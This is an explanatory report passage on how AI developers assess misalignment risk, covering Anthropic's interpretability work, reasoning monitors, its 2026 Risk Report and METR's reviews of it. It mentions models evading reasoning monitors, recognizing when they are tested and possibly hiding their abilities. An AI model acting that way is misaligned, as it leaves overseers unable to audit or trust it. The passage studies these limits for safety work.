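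Anthropic's interpretability team reduced its ambitions a year after DeepMind's team did. Lindsey gives practical reasons in the December 2026 update. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning will catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. The hacking incidents also made it necessary to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

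The update adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such translations. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they remain well short of Amodei's goal for 2027. The team has also kept some basic research on how models generalize from their training, so even after its pragmatic turn it is not relying on audits alone.

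### What present evidence can establish about one developer's models

An outside review published in October 2026 assesses how much such evidence can establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covering February to July of that year, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had called this risk very low, though not fully negligible, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

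One of the main claims in the 2026 argument is that severe misalignment that shows up in most situations, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim in four ways:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments with training deliberately designed to cause misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training used for these models was somewhat unlikely to produce it.
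- The company's assessment of the finished models makes it unlikely.

Only the last of these four supports is an audit of the models in question. The other three are generalizations about what training produces, drawn from other models or from knowledge of the process. Even Anthropic, which has the fullest access to these models, did not rely on auditing alone. All four supports may also be weakened by models recognizing when they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this may happen more often than it believes, and it could have distorted the assessments of earlier models as well as the latest one.

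METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the quality of the argument without testing the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

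Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was indeed most likely low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, which is again the problem of the missing detection rate. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

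Limited ability is a sound reason for reassurance, and researchers can check it by testing what a model can do, provided the model does not hide its abilities. But this reason will stop holding as models improve, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much fuller access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
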